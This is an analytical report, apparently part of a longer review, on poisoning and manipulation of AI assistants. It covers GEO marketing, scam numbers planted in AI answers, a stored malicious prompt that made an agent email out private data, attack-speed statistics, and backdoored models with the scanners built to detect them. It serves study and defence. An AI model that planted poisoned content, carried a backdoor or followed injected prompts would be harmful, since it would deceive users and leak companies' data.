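Suppose the insurer pays windscreen claims within three days but takes months to pay injury claims. It publishes 30 articles about windscreens, written to match the questions that people ask assistants, and none about injuries. Every sentence in the articles is true, but drivers who ask an assistant whether the insurer pays promptly now hear that it does.

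Marketers have good arguments for this. Companies have always chosen which facts to advertise, and nobody expects a brochure to list complaints. Clear answers to the questions people ask also help assistants answer correctly. Chen and Koudas found that, among pages on the same website, those with a paragraph closely matching users' questions received more citations. A company that publishes nothing leaves the subject to its rivals and to fraudsters. Tezign's *CCTV Exposes False GEO, Market Reshuffle!*, a vendor's account, distinguishes "toxic" optimisation, which relies on false or misleading content, from legitimate work to help AI recognise a brand accurately.

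The counterargument is that someone reading a brochure knows who wrote it and discounts it accordingly, whereas an assistant may blend the same text with news reports into one neutral-sounding answer. Li Fumin, a researcher at Shandong University of Finance and Economics whom Cheng quotes, objects that people then receive marketing without knowing it. Li was talking about fabricated promotion, but the objection also applies to true promotion.

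Caixin Global (2026), in an AI-generated summary of its own investigation, describes a more aggressive version of this practice in the stock market. An industry executive said that listed companies meet public relations firms and GEO providers before releasing their results, to shape the answers investors get from AI assistants. Providers charge about 50,000 yuan a quarter and guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask will see the preferred version. Clients also use the service to plant damaging information about competitors. The guarantee comes from the sellers, and it is far above anything Liu and colleagues measured on a subject with existing coverage.

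A set of true statements can still mislead, so truth alone can't mark the boundary. In securities law, for example, the US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that a half-truth can breach one of the main rules against misleading investors, although saying nothing does not.

The most workable way to separate marketing from retrieval poisoning is by whether the company hides its part in the material. If the insurer puts its 30 articles on its own website, an assistant can recognise the source and give it less weight. That is marketing, unless the articles leave out something that makes the assistant's answer misleading on a decision the reader is about to make, such as whether to buy the company's shares. If the insurer pays 30 supposedly independent reviewers to publish the same facts, that is retrieval poisoning even if every fact is accurate, because the company has faked agreement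 between independent sources and neither the assistant nor the reader can correct for it.

This boundary is hard to enforce. Liu and colleagues point out that an answer shows a page's address but not who paid for the page. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google now treats attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine as spam, but has difficulty stopping them at the source. China has no specific rules for GEO services, although lawyers writing in GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China* see the broadcast as a sign of fresh attention from regulators.

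### Fraudulent support numbers and wrong addresses

Fraudsters can exploit a company's good name without saying anything bad about it. *Engine Fault* (Woodard, October 2025) describes more than 150 fake support pages that imitated 14 airlines, including KLM, Delta and Lufthansa. Customers who called the numbers on those pages reached criminals.

Aurascape, which sells AI security, showed how scam phone numbers get into AI assistants' answers. Fraudsters had planted the numbers on popular blogs, in YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews, and on hacked government and university websites, which let them exploit the sites' reputations. In Aurascape's tests, an assistant gave a scam call centre's number as the official reservations line for Emirates, and a question about British Airways produced the same number.

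Gizmodo ran quick tests afterwards and did not get a fake number. AI companies may have corrected the published examples by then, or the answers may vary from one attempt to the next. But OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, records earlier victims who reported losing money after calling fraudulent numbers in Google's AI summaries.

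Assistants also give wrong contact details when nobody has attacked them. *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* reports a test by the marketing agency Seer Interactive. A wrong number may be out of date or belong to another department, so the 36% is not a rate of fraud.

The security company Netcraft ran a similar test on login pages in 2025. For Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models where to log in to 50 brands, using plain requests such as a customer might make after losing a bookmark. The answers contained 97 different domains:

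| Who controlled the domain | Domains | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The correct brand | 64 | 66% |
| Nobody, or an owner who had left it parked or empty | 28 | 29% |
| An unrelated business | 5 | 5% |

Netcraft's 34% is the share of different domains that were wrong, not the share of answers, so it doesn't support Netcraft's conclusion that more than one user in three could be sent to a site the brand doesn't own. If a model gives a bank's real address 99 times and an invented one once, half of its domains are wrong but only 1% of its answers are. The models Netcraft tested are also more than a year old, and current assistants often search the web before they answer.

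The 28 empty domains are still a risk, because a criminal can register one that nobody owns, copy the bank's login page and wait for the model to send customers there. An expired domain may be even more useful to the criminal if other websites still link to it. Chen and Koudas found that linked pages received 39.4% more citations than unlinked pages on the same website, but they measured the links after the citations and can't tell which came first.

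In one case, Netcraft also found that the top link the AI assistant Perplexity gave for logging in to the American bank Wells Fargo was an active phishing page, which imitated the bank's site and was hosted on Google's free website service. Netcraft says that smaller banks and credit unions fared worse than global brands in its test, probably because models' training data contains less about them.

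### Products that carry a stolen name

Criminals can also attract victims by putting a trusted name on their own AI product. The fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter worked this way, and so did earlier schemes aimed at the general public. In May 2023 Meta reported finding about ten families of malware that posed as ChatGPT or similar tools, and it blocked more than 1,000 web addresses that spread them.

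Netcraft describes an attacker who built a fake programming interface for Solana, a cryptocurrency network, and tried to use AI assistants to spread it to programmers. The interface sent payments to the attacker's wallet. The attacker promoted it through tutorials, forum answers and dozens of code repositories, posing as invented programmers with believable histories. Netcraft found at least five people who had copied the malicious code into their own projects, some of which showed signs of AI coding tools.

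Netcraft calls this poisoning of the assistants. The code spread to five victims, but they could have copied it by hand from a tutorial. Proving that an assistant suggested it would require a record of the conversation.

### Is there evidence of lasting loss?

None of the cases in this section includes a measured fall in the company's sales or its customers' trust. Most of the public evidence concerns publicity, or harm to people other than the company. The airline cases show that customers lost money, but not that passengers later avoided the airline. The GEO studies measure citations and wording but not purchases.

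The best-known fall in a company's share price after an AI failure followed an error, not an attack. In February 2023 Google's chatbot Bard made a factual mistake about a space telescope in an advertisement. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by almost 8% in a day, which took about $100 billion off its value. By May the shares were above their earlier price. The one-day fall is also hard to attribute to the mistake, because Microsoft had announced its own AI search engine the day before.

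Tay and Grok made headlines worldwide, but no clear commercial loss followed. Microsoft never brought Tay back, yet it became one of the largest sellers of AI. In July 2025, less than a week after the "MechaHitler" scandal, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Both companies may still have lost business from customers who left quietly or never signed up.

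Real damage could also be too small to show in a company's accounts. As an invented example, suppose 50,000 people a month ask an assistant for an airline's phone number, one answer in 200 gives a fraudster's number, and one in five people who receive that number loses money. The fraud would have 50 victims a month, and even if all of them stopped flying with the airline, its sales would hardly change. A regional bank with 20,000 customers would notice losing 50 a month within a few months.

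To measure the lasting loss of customers, a researcher would have to compare customers who saw the false answer with similar customers who did not, and follow both groups for months. AI companies know which users saw which answers, and the affected company knows which customers stayed, but neither has much reason to publish the result. The firms that do publish on the subject, such as Netcraft and Aurascape, sell protection against these attacks.

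## How fast these attacks are and how often they succeed

Most companies' AI systems "can be breached in just 16 minutes", according to Zscaler's *ThreatLabz 2026 AI Security Report* (2026). Other security companies published times of 22 seconds, 29 minutes, 20 hours and 14 days in the same year. These figures can all be right, because each measures the time between a different pair of events.

How long an attack takes depends on which events one measures between. Suppose that on a Monday somebody publishes a flaw in the software behind the insurer's assistant. On Tuesday a thief starts attacking the server, gets in after ten minutes and has copied the customer records forty minutes later. Before leaving, the thief adds a false entry to the list of approved garages. The assistant first pays that garage on Friday, and the insurer finds the entry in the autumn. This attack could be reported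 as taking a day, ten minutes, forty minutes, three days or several months.

A security test also measures the time until the assistant first gives an answer that the testers count as a failure, which is what Zscaler timed. Such a failure can happen without anyone gaining access to anything.

### From a published flaw to an attack

Langflow is a free program for building AI agents and retrieval systems by connecting boxes on a screen. On 17 March 2026 an advisory disclosed a flaw that let anyone who could reach a Langflow server run code on it without logging in. Sysdig, a company that sells cloud security, set up decoy servers with the flaw within hours. Its report, *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), found that the first attack arrived 20 hours after the advisory, although nobody had yet published working attack code.

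The first attackers only checked that the flaw worked. About 25 hours after the advisory, another attacker began collecting passwords and access keys from a decoy's settings. Over 48 hours, Sysdig recorded attacks from six internet addresses. Four sent identical code and probably belonged to one operator. Data stolen through the other two went to the same server, so there may have been only two attackers.

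Sysdig's headline, that attackers "compromised Langflow AI pipelines in 20 hours", overstates this evidence. Decoys show how soon attackers start trying, but not how many companies they reach. Decoys can also miss earlier attacks elsewhere, so the first attack on a real company may have come sooner. These attackers were looking for keys, and Sysdig describes no attempt to change a model or a document, though someone who can run code on such a server could probably change what it retrieves.

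Attackers moved just as quickly on other software. For flaws with published attack code, 88% of the exploitation that CrowdStrike (2026) observed between January and June 2026 came within 48 hours of the code's publication. The count excludes flaws that nobody attacked, so 88% is not the share of such flaws that attackers exploit within two days. Much of the early activity is also only testing. When a Linux flaw became public in April, tests based on the published code made up about 94% of the activity CrowdStrike saw in the first day.

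Some attackers exploit flaws before a patch exists. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, gives a mean time to exploitation of minus seven days for 2025, meaning seven days before the patch. Kutscher, who runs the consulting business of Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, describes such early exploitation as routine, but the mean alone can't establish that. The mean would also be minus seven days if attackers exploited nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it.

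Sysdig also cites Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks more than 83,000 flaws. In its data, the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to a matter of hours in 2024. Part of the drop may arise because older flaws have had more time to be exploited, though this is unlikely to explain all of it. Flaws from 2018 have had eight years for late first attacks to appear and lengthen the median, while flaws from the end of 2024 had had less than 18 months when Sysdig wrote.

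Companies take a median of about 20 days to install a patch, according to Sysdig. An insurer working at that pace would have left its Langflow server vulnerable for almost three weeks after the first attacks.

### From access to theft

CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminals who broke into a network in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from their first point of access to another machine, and the fastest took 27 seconds. This interval, called breakout time, can end before the intruder has stolen anything.

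Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) draws on more than 750 major incidents that the company's response team, Unit 42, analysed. In the fastest 25% of intrusions, attackers took data within 72 minutes, compared with 285 minutes a year earlier. The company's headline, "Attacks Now 4x Faster", doesn't mention that this comparison covers only the fastest intrusions, and the typical intrusion may have sped up much less. CrowdStrike describes one group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

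Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then hand their access to another group, which steals data or demands a ransom. Kutscher found that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection, under an arrangement made in advance. The 22 seconds therefore doesn't include the time taken to break in or to steal data.

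Palo Alto Networks attributes the faster thefts to AI, but its Unit 42 team acknowledges that much of attackers' AI use happens on their own computers, where investigators can't see it. The team reached the theft stage in 25 minutes in a simulated AI-assisted attack, which shows what is possible rather than what usually happens. The shorter hand-offs have an explanation that doesn't involve AI. CrowdStrike also says exploitation times were already shrinking before the most advanced models appeared, though it expects those models to shorten them further.

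Speed matters most to thieves who expect someone to notice them. In Mandiant's cases, intruders went undiscovered for a median of 14 days, but the median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had taken IT jobs under false pretences. The Binance thieves also spent months preparing. Someone who plants a false garage list is more like a spy than an extortionist, because the list earns money only while nobody notices it.

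Discovery takes far longer in IBM's annual survey of breached companies, where the average time to identify a breach is 183 days, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). A few very long cases can raise this mean well above the median, and IBM and Mandiant also study different companies.

### From planting to effect

For poisoning, the most important measure of speed is the time between planting the material and its first effect. A false document in a search index may take effect with the next question someone asks, while text planted for a model's training data has no effect until a new model is trained on it.

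The best timings of these attacks come from planted web pages, where anyone can see the effect in an assistant's answers. No comparable public timing exists for real attacks on training data, because nobody has traced a change in a company's model to text that an outsider planted.

| Interval | Case | Time | Whose systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of test to first failure | Automated scans by Zscaler | 16 minutes (median), 87 minutes for 90% of systems | Companies under test |
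| Start of attack to access | CodeWall's agent and McKinsey's Lilli | 2 hours | A real company |
| Start of attack to access | Binance, from the first infection to the wallet engineers' computers | June to October | A real company |
| Publication of a flaw to exploitation | Langflow | 20 hours | Decoys |
| Publication of attack code to exploitation | Attacks observed by CrowdStrike | Within 48 hours in 88% of cases | CrowdStrike's customers and decoys |
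| Access to another machine | Criminal intrusions in 2025 | 29 minutes (average), 27 seconds (fastest) | Real companies |
| Access to theft | Cases handled by Unit 42 | 72 minutes or less in the fastest quarter | Real companies |
| Malicious release to use of stolen logins | LiteLLM version 1.107.0, published on 21 October 2026 (not the March releases) | Within about 4.5 hours | Real companies |
| Planting to effect | Paid posts about an invented research topic | About an hour from publication to citation | A public assistant |
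| Planting to effect | The Apollo-9 wristband | Hours | Public assistants |
| Planting to effect | Text planted for a model's training data | No public measurement | None |
| Break-in to discovery | Cases handled by Mandiant | 14 days (median) | Real companies |
| Break-in to discovery | Breaches in IBM's survey | 183 days (mean) | Real companies |

Most of the short times in the table are for attackers who would take any victim, such as those who scanned for exposed Langflow servers. CodeWall's agent is the main exception.

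### Zscaler's 16 minutes

Zscaler ran automated attacks on AI systems in more than 25 companies' environments. It counted over 222,000 attacks, about 199,000 of which ran without a technical error. The median time to a system's first "critical failure" was 16 minutes. One system failed in a second, and 90% failed within 87 minutes.

The case study doesn't define "critical", and neither does the report's methodology page, which covers only a separate analysis of customers' AI traffic. Even so, the report's key findings replace "first critical failure" with "breached". In the press release, Zscaler (2026) wrote that most systems "could be compromised" in 16 minutes. The trade news site CIO Dive more carefully described the 16 minutes as the time to a first major failure.

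The most successful kinds of test input, or probe, show why the wording matters. Systems failed 49% of the probes for bias, 47% of those for off-topic answers and 45% of those on handling competitors. If the insurer's assistant chats about football or recommends a rival's policy, the insurer may be embarrassed, but no outsider has gained access to its systems or data. In categories closer to security, systems failed 45% of the manipulation probes, 33% of the privacy probes and 30% of the phishing probes.

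Zscaler's breakdown by type of risk also suggests that some failures had nothing to do with security. Zscaler lists security failures in 64 "pairs", a term it doesn't explain, and says these make up 67% of the total, which implies about 95 pairs. The other 31 or so had no security failure. Yet Zscaler reports at least one critical vulnerability in every system it tested.

To treat a failed probe as a breach, one has to accept six premises:

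- **The failure concerns security.** Many of the probes tested fairness, accuracy or staying on the subject.
- **The grading was correct.** Software presumably judged most of the 199,000 results, and the case study gives no error rate.
- **A real attacker could send the same input.** Anyone can write to a public chatbot, but an internal assistant normally requires a login or a planted document.
- **The attacker gains something.** A model that drafts a phishing email has misbehaved, but if it can't send the email and holds no private records, the attacker has gained only some text.
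- **Nothing else prevents the harm.** The insurer's assistant might agree to a fraudulent payment that its spending limit then blocks.
- **The tested companies resemble most others.** Zscaler doesn't explain how it chose them, and companies that agree to such tests may be unusual.

The privacy and manipulation probes probably satisfy the first premise. Zscaler publishes nothing that would settle the rest.

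The 16 minutes also depends on the scanner's speed. If it sends r probes a minute and each has the same small, independent chance p of causing a critical failure, the median time to the first one is about

ln 2 / (p × r) minutes.

Doubling the number of probes per minute halves the time to failure, even though the system is no weaker. If p and r had been the same for every system, 90% of them would have failed within 53 minutes. It actually took 87 minutes, so the systems or the scans must have varied a good deal.

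The number of attacks makes it less striking that every system failed at least once. The 199,000 attacks were spread over 25 environments, or about 8,000 each. A system with a 99.9% chance of resisting each attack would still almost certainly fail at least once in 8,000 independent attacks. Zscaler adds that the first test found a critical vulnerability in 72% of companies. A "test" here is probably a whole batch of probes, because if it were a single probe lasting a few seconds, the median time to failure should also be a few seconds.

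One of Zscaler's charts looks unreliable. It ranks eight attack strategies by success rate, with one-shot attacks, which use a single message, first at 60%. It lists the same sample size, 135,443, for all eight. That would add up to more than a million attacks, almost five times the study's total, and it conflicts with Zscaler's statement that one-shot attacks had the largest sample. The chart also shows a success rate of only 25% for one-shot attacks with retries, although retrying should raise the rate. The retries may have faced harder probes, but the chart also repeats the previous chart's caption, which makes a production error more likely. The ranking is weak support for Zscaler's conclusion that "simplicity wins".

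The study gives companies a good reason not to rely on a model's refusals to protect their data or money. In the systems that Zscaler tested, safeguards often failed against many kinds of probe, and an automated tool usually took no more than an hour and a half to find a failure that Zscaler considered critical. Zscaler sells red-team testing for AI and software that blocks such attacks, which gives it a motive to use the word "breached" but isn't evidence that its counts are wrong.

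### One try or thirty-two

Suppose that a malicious message gets past an assistant's safeguards 8% of the time. If the tries are independent, the chance that 32 of them all fail is 0.92^32, or about 7%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.92^32 ≈ 93%.

An attack on an assistant may succeed 8% of the time in a single attempt, but 93% of the time at least once in 32 attempts. Both success rates are correct, but a company selling the assistant would probably quote the first, and a company selling protection for it would probably quote the second. Even if a safeguard stops 99% of attempts, at least one of 32 will get through about 28% of the time.

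Repeated attempts are rarely independent. If 8% of malicious messages always worked and the other 92% never did, the average success rate would still be 8%, but an attacker would gain nothing by sending the same message 32 times. Most systems probably fall between this extreme and full independence. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the largest agents obeyed a rare-string trigger on 1.8% of single attempts. Independent attempts would have raised that to 44% over 32 attempts, but the measured rate was 10.5%. Assuming independence can therefore overstate the danger several times over. Attempts may be closer to independent if the attacker changes the wording each time.

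The number of tries an attacker gets depends on the attack. Someone typing into a public chatbot may get thousands. The garage's ally gets one for each estimate submitted, and someone who poisons pretraining data gets one for each new model. A stored instruction can repeat an attack without further action by the attacker. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes a test in which a red team used a permissions flaw to save a malicious prompt in a user's profile. The AI agent then emailed private data to the red team every time that user logged in.

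Failed tries can also give the attacker away. If each failure carries a 20% chance that the company notices and blocks the attacker for good, the chance of ever succeeding at 8% per try is

0.08 / (1 − 0.92 × 0.80) ≈ 30%,

however long the attacker is prepared to continue. Without that risk, an attacker making independent tries would succeed eventually.

The number of targets matters in a similar way. At an 8% success rate, a criminal who sends one message to each of 1,000 companies can expect 80 successes, and may not care which companies those are. But an attacker who wants a particular insurer to pay a particular garage can't make up for a low success rate by trying other companies.

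### How many companies report an attack on AI?

IBM's survey is one of the few sources that give a percentage for attacks on companies' AI. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviews people at organisations that have suffered a data breach, and IBM funds and analyses the research. The 2026 edition covers breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% of these organisations reported a breach that targeted an AI model or application (IBM, 2026). ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) gives the share as 21%, up from 13% a year earlier.

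This figure covers only organisations that had already suffered a breach. If one company in ten had a breach during the period (an invented figure) and the survey were representative, about 2% of all companies would have had a breach that targeted AI. But ComplexDiscovery points out that the researchers chose the sample by judgement, so the usual margins of error don't apply. They also relied on the organisations' own accounts and didn't test whether those that declined to take part differed from those that did. IBM sells the kind of products that the findings favour.

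The rise from 13% to 21% is uncertain too. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), a further 8% of breached organisations were unsure whether their breach had involved an AI security incident. If all of them had answered yes, the 2025 figure would have been 21%. Better recognition of such incidents could explain some or all of the increase. The two surveys also used different samples.

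"Targeted AI" covers much more than poisoning. The two most common causes in 2026, at 27% each, were badly configured cloud services and compromised programming interfaces, applications or plug-ins. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) attributes many of the breaches to weaknesses in the surrounding systems rather than flaws in a particular model. A theft like the one through the Drift chatbot would presumably fall into this category, although it involved no poisoning.

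In the 2025 survey, 13% of the breached organisations had an AI incident. Of these, 15% reported data poisoning and 17% reported prompt injection, though they could choose more than one answer. Data poisoning was therefore reported by about 2% of all the breached organisations, or about a dozen in a sample of 600. If even the most common causes in 2026 each accounted for no more than 27% of the AI incidents, data poisoning affected fewer than 6% of the breached organisations that year.

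Even that dozen depends on what the respondents meant by poisoning. Mandiant describes a client whose leaders wanted protection against training-data poisoning, although their application only sent requests to an outside model and had no training data. The same report uses "data poisoning" for tampering with chat history stored in a user's browser, which doesn't affect the model's training. If a survey offers "data poisoning" as an answer without strictly defining it, respondents may use the term in any of these senses.

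According to CrowdStrike's February report, attackers put malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organisations in 2025. These were real attacks, but they may not have resembled a hidden instruction in a customer's document. Kutscher describes a password-stealing program that looks for AI tools on a computer it has already infected, then gives them ready-made prompts to search for configuration files.

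Ordinary break-ins remain the better-documented danger. In Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of breaches. Mandiant's figure for 2025 is 32%. Kutscher does not regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and systemic failures. That judgement predates the LiteLLM and Binance attacks, but both also relied on familiar failures, such as a key that nobody cancelled.

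Year-on-year comparisons can mislead as well. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike's count of intrusions now includes automated attacks. Earlier editions counted only intrusions in which a person typed commands. Overall activity rose by about 4%, compared with 27% a year earlier. If CrowdStrike didn't adjust the older total, intrusions under the old definition may have fallen.

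### Attacks that never enter the count

A poisoning can appear in a public count only if the company notices it, recognises it as deliberate and tells somebody. Suppose 1,000 poisonings happen in a year. If companies notice a fifth of them, recognise half of those as attacks and disclose a tenth of the ones they recognise, the public learns of ten. The public would also learn of ten if only ten happened and every victim disclosed its attack, so the number of known cases isn't enough to work out how many happened.

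Poisoning is harder to notice than theft or extortion. In IBM's 2025 survey, the organisations' own security teams and tools found half of the breaches, well-meaning outsiders found 31%, and the attackers announced the remaining 19%. A ransom gang has to reveal itself to get paid, whereas an attacker who poisons data has every reason to stay quiet. IBM's average of 183 days also covers only breaches that somebody eventually found.

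Kutscher describes espionage software that stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, while a standard policy is to keep activity logs for only 90 days. A company that finds a planted file after a year may no longer have the logs that would show who put it there.

Disclosure rules don't fill the gap, because breach-notification laws mostly concern personal data. A false entry in a garage list usually exposes no personal data, so the insurer might not have to report it. The insurer would also have good commercial reasons not to disclose that its assistant had been paying a fraudster.

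The AI Incident Database and MITRE's 68 case studies can show that a kind of attack has happened, but they can't be used to calculate a rate because neither records how many systems were exposed to it. The AI Incident Database collects publicly reported cases, including accidents and pranks such as the false report of the president's death. MITRE's case studies include research exercises as well as crimes.

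Government records have similar limits. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a catalogue of software flaws that attackers have exploited, and it added an earlier Langflow flaw in May 2025. The new flaw was not yet in the catalogue when Sysdig published its account two days after the March 2026 advisory, even though attackers had already targeted the decoys. The catalogue also lists flaws rather than victims, and it doesn't cover attacks that need no software flaw, such as when someone with upload permission adds a false document.

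Even with a complete list of victims, the share of companies affected should be calculated only among those exposed to the attack. Mandiant finds that most organisations either use outside models as they are or connect them to their own documents and tools. A smaller but growing number train models. If investigators confirmed that two companies had their own training data poisoned in a year, that would be 1% of 200 companies that train models, but 0.02% of 10,000 companies that use AI. For poisoned search documents, the denominator would be the companies that use retrieval.

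An audit of randomly chosen companies would give a better estimate than waiting for victims to come forward. Suppose auditors examined the document stores of 300 companies that use retrieval and found nothing planted. They could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such companies' stores contained planted documents that the audit could detect, because 0.99^300 is about 5%. The auditors would still need a way to recognise a planted document that looks like a genuine one.

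## What prevents, reveals and undoes a poisoning

An auditor who knows where a false garage list is can delete it in seconds. Keeping such a list out, noticing it and correcting the decisions it caused take much more work, and each needs different measures. Prevention stops an attacker from planting material, or stops the material from doing harm. Detection reveals that something is wrong. Recovery restores a clean system and corrects what the old one did.

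A measure can prevent, reveal or undo a poisoning without doing the other two. A limit on automatic payments prevents large losses, but the false list stays in the index and nobody learns of it. A nightly backup lets the insurer restore last week's system prompt but doesn't reveal that anyone has changed it. An alert about a changed prompt is little help with recovery if nobody kept the old version.

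### Who may write, and what the company records

The insurer can keep outsiders' text separate from its own rules. If the assistant searches uploaded estimates in one index and policy documents in another, a garage's text can't pass for policy. The insurer can review changes to the system prompt the same way it reviews changes to software. It can let the assistant's memory store a customer's preferred language but not notes about payments. The payment service can look up each garage in a database instead of relying on the assistant's reading of a document. A planted notice might then still mislead a customer, but it couldn't trigger a payment.

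Training data is harder to protect because the insurer wants to include letters from outsiders. Limiting how many letters come from any one garage helps, but a simple backdoor may need only a few dozen, and several garages could work together to supply them.

Limits on access also do nothing about people who have permission to write. In May 2025 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and its American, British and New Zealand counterparts published joint guidance on securing the data behind AI systems. They recommend recording each item's provenance, meaning where it came from and what has happened to it since. The record should be a ledger that people can add to but can't alter unnoticed. One way to build it is to give each entry a hash that also covers the hash before it:

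h(i) = H( entry(i), h(i − 1) ).

Here H is the function that computes the hash. If somebody alters entry 40, its hash changes, and so does every later one. Anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash can see that the ledger no longer matches that copy. The agencies also advise companies to check the database's certificate before each training run, and to abort the run and audit the data if the check fails.

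A provenance record won't stop a garage from sending a false letter, because it only records who sent it. The record is mainly useful afterwards, when the insurer learns that one letter was false and needs to find everything else from the same source.

### What a signature proves

To sign a file, a publisher computes its hash and combines it with a private key. Anyone can check the resulting signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the file hasn't changed since someone with the private key signed it, but not that the file was clean at the time or that the signer was entitled to use the key. LiteLLM's official process built and signed the malicious version of October 2026, so a customer who checked the signature would have found it valid.

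Certificates about training data have the same weakness. The agencies advise companies to ask model developers to certify that their data contained no known compromised material, but a developer can honestly certify this even if the model was trained on poisoned data that nobody has noticed.

Companies can also pin their software by recording the exact version and hash of every package and refusing anything else. Pinning would have kept the malicious LiteLLM releases off any machine that already had a clean version. But it also keeps out security fixes, and attackers were trying to exploit the Langflow flaw within 20 hours of its disclosure.

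One compromise is to accept urgent fixes after a quick review and wait a few days before installing any other release. PyPI blocked the October version of LiteLLM 104 minutes after it appeared, so a one-day wait would have been enough. But waiting works only if other customers install the release first and one of them notices the problem, so it would fail against a package that does harm only on the insurer's network.

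### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Before accepting a new model, a company usually tests it on typical requests. A backdoored model passes because those requests rarely contain the trigger. The company can't test every possible trigger, since ten thousand common words alone make about 50 million pairs.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested agents with backdoors that leak data when a request contains a trigger, a certain combination of ordinary words. The backdoors worked on more than 94% of requests with the trigger. Those with triggers of two or more words fired on at most 0.3% of 5,000 general requests, and those with the longest triggers on about 0.1%. At that rate, a tester who sends 100 such requests has about a 90% chance of never setting off the backdoor. To notice a leak, the tester would also have to inspect what the agent did, because its reply might look normal.

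According to *What the Model Cannot See* (2026), anyone who knows a backdoor's trigger can expose the backdoor with simple queries that contain the trigger, but tests of the model's output without it fail. Researchers have therefore built scanners that look for signs of a trigger inside the model.

### How backdoor scanners work

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It relies on models' tendency to memorise training data. When the scanner feeds a poisoned model the special markers that structure a conversation, the model often reproduces fragments of the examples used to poison it, including the trigger. The scanner collects recurring strings from this text and tests each one.

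A real trigger has two effects that the scanner can measure. The model concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes far more predictable. Engineers measure unpredictability by entropy,

−Σ p log p,

where p is the probability of each possible output. A request for a poem has many plausible answers, so entropy is high. If a trigger always produces the same sentence, entropy falls almost to zero. The scanner also doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because partial or corrupted versions often work too.

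*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with planted fixed outputs and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner was less dependable with a backdoor that produced insecure code, because varied outputs don't converge on a single answer.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would pass 13 in a row about 5.5% of the time (0.8^13). Even a 1% rate would be a problem for a site that hosts many models. If ten of 10,000 uploads were poisoned, the scanner would find about nine of them and wrongly flag about 100 others. A company checking a single model could more easily tolerate a 1% rate, since a false alarm would only make it choose another model.

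*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler search on a collection of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The tester has the model's weights and knows what behaviour to look for, such as complying with harmful requests, but doesn't know the trigger. The search added each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 configurations and in the top three in 17.

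The researchers had included the trigger among the candidates and inserted every candidate at the position used in training, so a real search would be harder. The test requires about 3.6 million model answers, and trying every ordered pair of those tokens would require more than 86 billion.

Many of the highest-ranked strings were jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards without any backdoor. In one model with 4 billion weights, 97% of random candidates made a safety classifier give the wrong label, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. A second measurement, based on how strongly each input engages the weights behind a refusal, removed most of these false hits. Three more elaborate search methods never found the planted trigger.

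### Comparing a model with a clean one

Other methods compare the suspect model with a second one. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) subtract the weights of the original model from those of its fine-tuned version. They find the directions in which the weights changed most and translate them into a ranked list of words. If fine-tuning taught a model to talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top. Their best method put a word that named the backdoor among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings, all based on a model with 4 billion weights.

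This score measures how useful the list would be to a human reader. The researchers knew the right word in advance, but a real auditor would have to recognise it. Another of the team's methods appeared to succeed because it ranked the trigger highly. That result was misleading, because the method also ranked the trigger highly for a control model trained to give normal answers to prompts containing it.

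The insurer could use such a comparison to see what the model learned from the company's own 20,000 claims. But a backdoor already in the developer's original model would be in both sets of weights and largely cancel out.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for hidden behaviour without needing the original version of the suspect model. They train another public model, assumed to be clean, to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, and the two models diverge on prompts at or near the trigger.

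One of their backdoors responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. On trigger prompts, the divergence was 204 standard deviations above its average on ordinary prompts, compared with 3.7 on near misses. The second figure matters more to a tester who doesn't know the trigger and can only hope to come close to it. The researchers had also chosen a few groups of test prompts to be close to triggers. One of the study's backdoors showed only weak signs of the memorisation that Microsoft's scanner relies on.

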